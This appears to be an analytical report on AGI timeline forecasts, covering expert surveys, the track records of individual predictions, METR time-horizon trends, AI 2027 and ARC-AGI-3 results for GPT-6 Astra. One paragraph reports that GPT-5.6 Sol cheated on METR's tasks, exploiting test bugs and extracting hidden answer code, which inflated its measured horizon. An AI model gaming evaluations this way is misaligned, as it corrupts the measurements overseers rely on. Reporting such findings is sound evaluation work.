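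The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it is easy to misread. Someone who gave all the experts' median answers would put the overall chance of AGI at only 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and it would not reach 50% until about 2057. The AI Impacts method has no such condition, since its curves all eventually rise to 100%, and it records an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

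LEAP's date is surprisingly later than the AI Impacts date of 2047, even though LEAP is more recent and its definition leaves out physical work. One reason may be that its panel includes economists and policy specialists, and another may be that AGI has to be on sale and win a vote. The choice of participants can matter even more than the definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the AI Digest survey, whose participants gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than the researchers in the 2023 survey.

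Superforecasters seem to expect advanced AI sooner than they once did. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament they expected "advanced AI" in 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, but that question used a different definition. LEAP avoided that problem by asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters the same question in 2025 and 2026. They estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

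The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed people about the route to AGI instead of the date. In its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. A researcher could hold this view and still expect someone to find a better approach within five years, though many readers took the result as a forecast that AGI was far away. It is also unclear how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach", and nobody can judge whether the 76% were right without settling that. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, for example, was already in use in 2025 but has since grown enormously.

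### Predictions before 2012

Individual experts have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Forty years later, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 they were still far from that.

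For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed.

If people choose "about twenty years" whatever the state of the technology, that answer provides almost no information. But Armstrong and Sotala could not show that predictions whose deadlines had not passed by 2012 were wrong. Their evidence is also of little use for judging predictions with deadlines of a year or two, which have become more common since then.

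### Recent predictions and how they turned out

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, grades well-known predictions. By September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven and judged that only one had come true. The site chooses "the loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is not an estimate of how often AI predictions in general come true. The table includes all five settled predictions, along with two by sceptics.

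| Speaker and date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | The number of radiologists grew |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Models answered such questions correctly within about a year |
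| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, AI safety researchers, February 2022 | At least a 16% chance (Yudkowsky) or an 8% chance (Christiano) of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 | AI reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, December 2024 | AI will increasingly likely "superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025" | Missed on most readings |
| Gary Marcus, AI critic, January 2025 | AI agents will be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable" | Mostly right, but less so for programming |
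| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | Missed for the industry as a whole |

Several of these verdicts depend on what the speaker meant. Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger judges his prediction by employment. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and there is still a shortage, so as career advice the prediction was clearly wrong. But in 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A system can be better than radiologists at reading some kinds of scan without doing the rest of their job.

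Amodei did not say whose code he meant. AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that assesses predictions with the help of AI, puts AI's share of production code at 27% to 41%. In October 2025, Amodei said that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He said this a month after his deadline, and most people who heard the original remark would have assumed he meant programmers in general.

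AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's prediction as missed. Programmers were using agents widely by the end of 2025, so one could reasonably say that agents had joined one part of the workforce. Altman also wrote that they might "materially change the output of companies". That is a higher standard, but his use of "may" makes it hard to prove him wrong. Marcus allowed an exception for "very narrow use cases", so both predictions can look correct if programming counts as narrow.

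Musk gave no test for intelligence. A 2025 chatbot could supply more facts than any one person, but *A Definition of AGI* found a severe weakness in GPT-5's long-term memory. LeCun's words were about what a model could learn from text, so the obvious way to check his claim was to ask a model. His supporters can still say that he meant real understanding of the physical world, and that developers may have trained later models on his example.

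The only success listed on AI Forecast Ledger is Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast. However, he had given the gold medal a probability of only "at least 16%". If he is scored at exactly 16%, his Brier score is 0.71, and Christiano's is 0.85. Yudkowsky was closer, but calling his forecast a "hit" hides that both men gave the outcome a low probability.

A generous judge can also count a vague prediction as a success. AI Prophecy Index lists a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that big technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The site marks it as confirmed because the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon together took in more than $270 billion. The forecast may well have come true, but that total doesn't show it, because much of the money paid for ordinary storage and computing.

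### Incentives, inside knowledge and missed dates

Company leaders benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe the company's products will soon do much more. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the boldest predictions are partly motivated by marketing. Sceptics have incentives too. A critic who gained a following by doubting AI progress may lose readers by changing his mind, and a researcher may not want to admit that a rival method works.

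Leaders also know things that outsiders don't. They see models months before release and decide how much to spend on the next ones. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis hinted that a Millennium Prize Problem might be solved within a year and a half. Anthropic, not his company, proved the Riemann hypothesis about four months after the end of that period. But a reader who had taken him fairly seriously would have been closer to the truth than the Metaculus forecasters who expected to wait decades.

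Inside knowledge is more useful for predicting what a company's next models will be able to do than for predicting how quickly millions of other people will start using them. Hinton, Altman and Amodei all had trouble predicting adoption, though each could point to a narrower setting where he had been more accurate. A leader's claim that "our model will be able to do this" therefore deserves more weight than a claim that "companies will have stopped hiring people to do this".

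A company's spending can be more informative than its leaders' statements. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in computing as a useful signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. A company's published target is weaker evidence because it may be deliberately ambitious. According to AI Prophecy Index, Altman has set a goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Missing either date would not show that he privately thought success was likely.

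Defenders of bold predictions often object that one missed date does not refute a later one. They are right that the event may still happen. Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Amodei also predicted AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. His missed prediction about code does not settle this one, which is open until the end of 2027.

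When a predicted date passes without the event, the event can become slightly more likely the following year. If someone is certain that an event will happen within ten years and considers each year equally likely, each year has a 10% chance. If it doesn't happen in the first year, each of the remaining nine has about an 11% chance.

The miss still counts against the person who made the prediction. Making the same prediction every year, however, shows no ability to tell when an event is coming. If the event happens in the twentieth year, someone who predicted it every year will have been right once and wrong nineteen times. A sceptic who said "not this year" each time will have been right nineteen times but wrong in the year that matters most.

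### How far to move on hearing a prediction

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much a prediction should change one's own estimate. It uses odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the prediction if it is true) / (chance of hearing it if it is false)

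Suppose a reader starts with the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the LEAP experts' median answers. Then someone announces that AGI, as LEAP defines it, will or won't arrive by then. The percentages below are invented, but they show why the speaker's habits matter.

| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if AGI arrives by 2039 | Chance of saying it if it doesn't | Ratio | New estimate |
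|---|---|---|---|---|
| An optimistic company leader says yes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| The same leader says no | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| A habitual sceptic says no | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 16% |
| The same sceptic says yes | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |

The leader's "yes" moves the estimate only from 20% to 27%, because the leader would probably have said yes anyway. The sceptic's "no" has a similarly small effect. A statement from either person is much more informative when it goes against their habits or interests.

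A speaker's record can replace the invented percentages. Suppose an investor has made 20 bold predictions about AI and 5 came true, so the odds were 5/15, or 0.33. If good forecasters had given those events an average chance of 15%, the odds without the investor's prediction were about 0.18. Dividing 0.33 by 0.18 gives a ratio of about 1.9, which raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 32%. The investor was wrong three times out of four but still deserves some weight, because the predictions came true more often than good forecasters expected. If the forecasters had given the same events a 40% chance, the ratio would be 0.5 and the estimate should fall to 11%.

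Twenty predictions are too few to establish the ratio precisely. With 5 successes out of 20, the investor's true success rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, which would put the new estimate between 12% and 58%. Most public figures have far fewer settled predictions, so a sensible default is a ratio close to 1, perhaps between 0.7 and 1.5, until they have a longer record.

The reader should also count each piece of information only once. If a second company leader makes the same prediction from independent evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.5 again raises the estimate from 27% to 36%, but if the second leader is repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 27%. LEAP's experts had also heard years of predictions from Musk, Altman and Amodei before they answered, so their 20% already takes those claims into account, and only a prediction that adds new information should change it.

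## How to read a date that comes from extending a trend

Some forecasters publish the calculation behind their date, so readers can check the steps as well as the forecaster's record. Most of these calculations extend a trend, and since March 2025 the most popular trend has been METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

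### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times skilled professionals, whom it pays to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. In METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

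Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points gives a success rate of about 26% on eight-hour tasks.

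The 50% chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, not the odds on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

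Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. GPT-2's 50% horizon was two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes in early 2025. That is about ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every seven months.

The doubling time depends on the period it is measured over. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, still gave 196 days for the long-run trend. By November 2026 the recent figure was about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Over a year, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles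 every seven months and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

### LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026

In April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what the longest would be by the end of December, about 8.4 months later. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the formula gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours. If it doubles every four months, the formula gives about 6.4 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5.

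On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The seven-month trend predicted that models would reach that level at about the end of November, and the four-month trend predicted late August. One model can be well above the trend by chance or because its developer made a special effort, so this result alone does not show that the doubling time had changed. But the experts' forecast implied that a second such model was unlikely in the remaining seven months.

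The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and these forecasts were much more cautious. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which would last until September 2027 if each took seven months, or until February 2027 if each took four. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030 would require a doubling time of two and a half years or more. The experts therefore seem to have extended the trend for eight months and then expected it to slow sharply. But the two medians may come from different people, and some panelists may have doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons.

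### Measurements at the top of the scale

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind its 2026 figures. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. To find a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models fail very few. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart.

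Cheating can change the measured horizon even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

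*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published in November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. That would be twice what LEAP's median expert expected for the end of the year and close to what a four-month doubling time predicts, but how steeply the success rate falls with task length may well have changed since GPT-5.

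### From computing power to a date

Forecasters were using trends to predict when advanced AI would arrive before METR drew its graph. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on comparisons with biology, known as biological anchors. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs in learning what an adult knows. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total over 32 years, or a billion seconds, is about 10²⁴. Another anchor was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ calculations. Several others used neural networks roughly comparable to the brain.

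Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected when falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms would make the required computing affordable. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The result depended heavily on the weights. If affordable computing grew tenfold every two years, it would take 34 years to go from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹.

Her shorter forecasts also proved too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, she noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

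### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The best-known use of the time horizon is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It draws on trends, war games and expert feedback to describe how AI might progress until the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company, speeds up research on better AI and becomes superintelligent within the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because they gave substantial probability to much longer waits.

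In one curve behind the scenario, each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the one before, and the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve. The curve was too steep for 2025, but Mythos reached 3.1 hours by May 2026, so METR's measurements were then only months behind it.

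The same group, the AI Futures Project, released its AI Futures Model around the start of 2026. The model's first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters choose the time horizon they think such a system would need, then estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) that horizon requires. The model projects effective compute forward, with AI speeding up the research as it improves. Later milestones include a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace research staff as the automated coder could replace programmers, and an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group labels AGI in its charts.

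| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year, medians later | |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Faster doubling and a lower required horizon |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Two new methods |
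| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the authors) | METR's study of Anthropic |

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its authors' forecasts to earlier dates. During 2025 they had moved towards the later dates of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow AI progress. In the update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

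The second change was a judgement about what the trend means, which no measurement could have settled. By itself it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. Extending the trend from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to one working year (2,000 hours), at a constant four months per doubling, gives autumn 2029. His median was more than a year earlier, mainly because the model allows progress to accelerate.

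By August the group considered the choice of a required horizon a serious weakness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, which Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

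Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. They also use their own judgement to adjust a model's output. The model behind AI 2027 gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for errors in the model.

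### Feedback from AI-assisted research

The November revision came from a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that these estimates put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

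Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material can be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

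Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why a doubling of overall progress would be such a large effect. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and growth in training compute is another. If AI doubles the total by improving algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product:

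pace = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays the same, a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas also become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

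The equal weights are an assumption. If labour contributed only a third and experiments two thirds, the same pace would need 8 to 27 times as much labour. A shortage of computing power for experiments would then hold progress back much more, however capable AI researchers became.

### How the authors grade themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real AI progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If a benchmark takes nine months to rise as far as it did in six months of the scenario, the pace is 67%. The paper puts the overall pace for 2025 at roughly 65%. The main ways of combining the results gave 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. The paper estimates that if progress continued at 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027,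 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing, so part of the increase may come from the change in what they counted. They judged the scenario's account of early 2026, which focused on coding automation, to be very accurate, and its account of mid-2026 to be less accurate because China had not consolidated its AI projects as described. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

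This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, although its writers graded it themselves. Progress was slower than in the scenario but far faster than most surveys of the time implied. The record supports the scenario's account of coding and benchmarks up to 2026. The predicted date for its central claim, that automated research will rapidly produce superintelligence, has not yet arrived.

### Objections to extending the trend

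Sceptics question the choice of curve, since the early part of an S-curve can look exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It sees no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling, but a ceiling may still exist.

Extending a trend can also give a date that is too late. *Think Fast* estimated models' time horizon without written reasoning, meaning how long a task they can do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, about five months after that data ended, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. *Think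 Fast* had forecast that this progress would take two to four years.

A related objection is that equal increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, so a benchmark can rank models but cannot show whether progress is speeding up. METR can reply that hours of human work are meaningful in themselves, whatever they show about ability. That reply supports a forecast of eight-hour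 tasks, but not one that treats a certain number of hours as equivalent to AGI.

Errors in the human times matter less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about these times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

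The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, and most have answers that a computer can check. METR warns that models do worse on messy tasks and that horizons on valuable work in different fields may differ by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that its task times reflect how long a new hire without background knowledge of the project would take. In METR's November update, its staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

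Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data from inside AI companies. He extended METR's results with a broader index of benchmarks and put the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at 26.7 hours in September 2026. By his calculation, this was 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks and 177 times the horizon on Google's. These multiples imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, so the gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate.

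Some of the gap at 80% may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible or badly described, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A constant gap would only delay a forecast. Even a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, dates that rely on METR's doubling time will be much too early for ordinary research work.

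Finally, the trend depends on spending. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast pace to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning. In early 2026 it predicted that growth would slow that year or the next, once such training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no slowdown yet. If half of progress comes from growth in computing power and that growth halves, a four-month doubling time becomes 5.3 months. The AI Futures Model includes slower growth in computing power and staff, but weighs it against the speed-up from AI research. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test these assumptions, because such models increasingly shape policy and investment.

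### How far the date moves

The table below shows when a model would reach three possible targets, starting from Mythos's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000. In the last row, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year | Three working years |
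|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 | September 2032 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | February 2029 | August 2029 |
| 4 months, then 10% faster each time | November 2027 | June 2028 | August 2028 |

The dates span almost five years, though every row starts from the same measurement. For a target of one working year, changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds 28 months. Tripling the target adds only six months if the doubling time is four months, and two months if progress keeps accelerating. In the last row, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, in September 2029, so on that assumption the choice of target hardly changes the date.

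Someone who hears "the trend points to 2028" should ask for the starting horizon, the success rate, the doubling time, the target and any assumed acceleration, then change each one in turn to see how far the date moves. If a plausible change moves it by two years, the forecast should be a range at least that wide. They should also ask why reaching the target would amount to AGI, since even an AI that reliably completed a year-long programming project might be unable to run a school or win a lawsuit.

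## How to test a claim against benchmarks: GPT-6 Astra and "the AGI era"

Some company leaders say AGI is already here. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he thought AGI had arrived but left the verdict "up to the reader".

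When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He was even vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

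Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X three days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". The full post, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, also mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and the 400,000 chips "coming online next". Huang had made the same claim in March, before Astra existed. According to Fortune (2026), the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI". Nvidia had earlier used another standard, top-tier scores on professional exams. Huang mentioned neither test in his September post. Since he sells the chips and had already announced AGI once, his post is weak evidence about Astra.

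Brockman pointed to one result, which is the easiest part of the claim to check. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he posted on launch day that a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated".

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, scores rose slowly at first, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which the company had trained on the benchmark's public examples, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.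 Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and Astra scores 95% on it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of still puzzles. In the format *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so they must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used by ARC Prize to test models, and 55 are private and used for a competition.

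ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squaring the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. Squaring makes progress look abrupt, because an agent that cuts its actions on a level from four times the baseline to the baseline goes from about 6% to 100%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

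In spring 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and examines 160 of their games. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as *Tetris* and *Breakout*. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It kept that assumption in the second level, where it got stuck.

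Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses, the software around a model during a test. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness used two features of OpenAI's service. One kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised the earlier part of a game when the record grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does.

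| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
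| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

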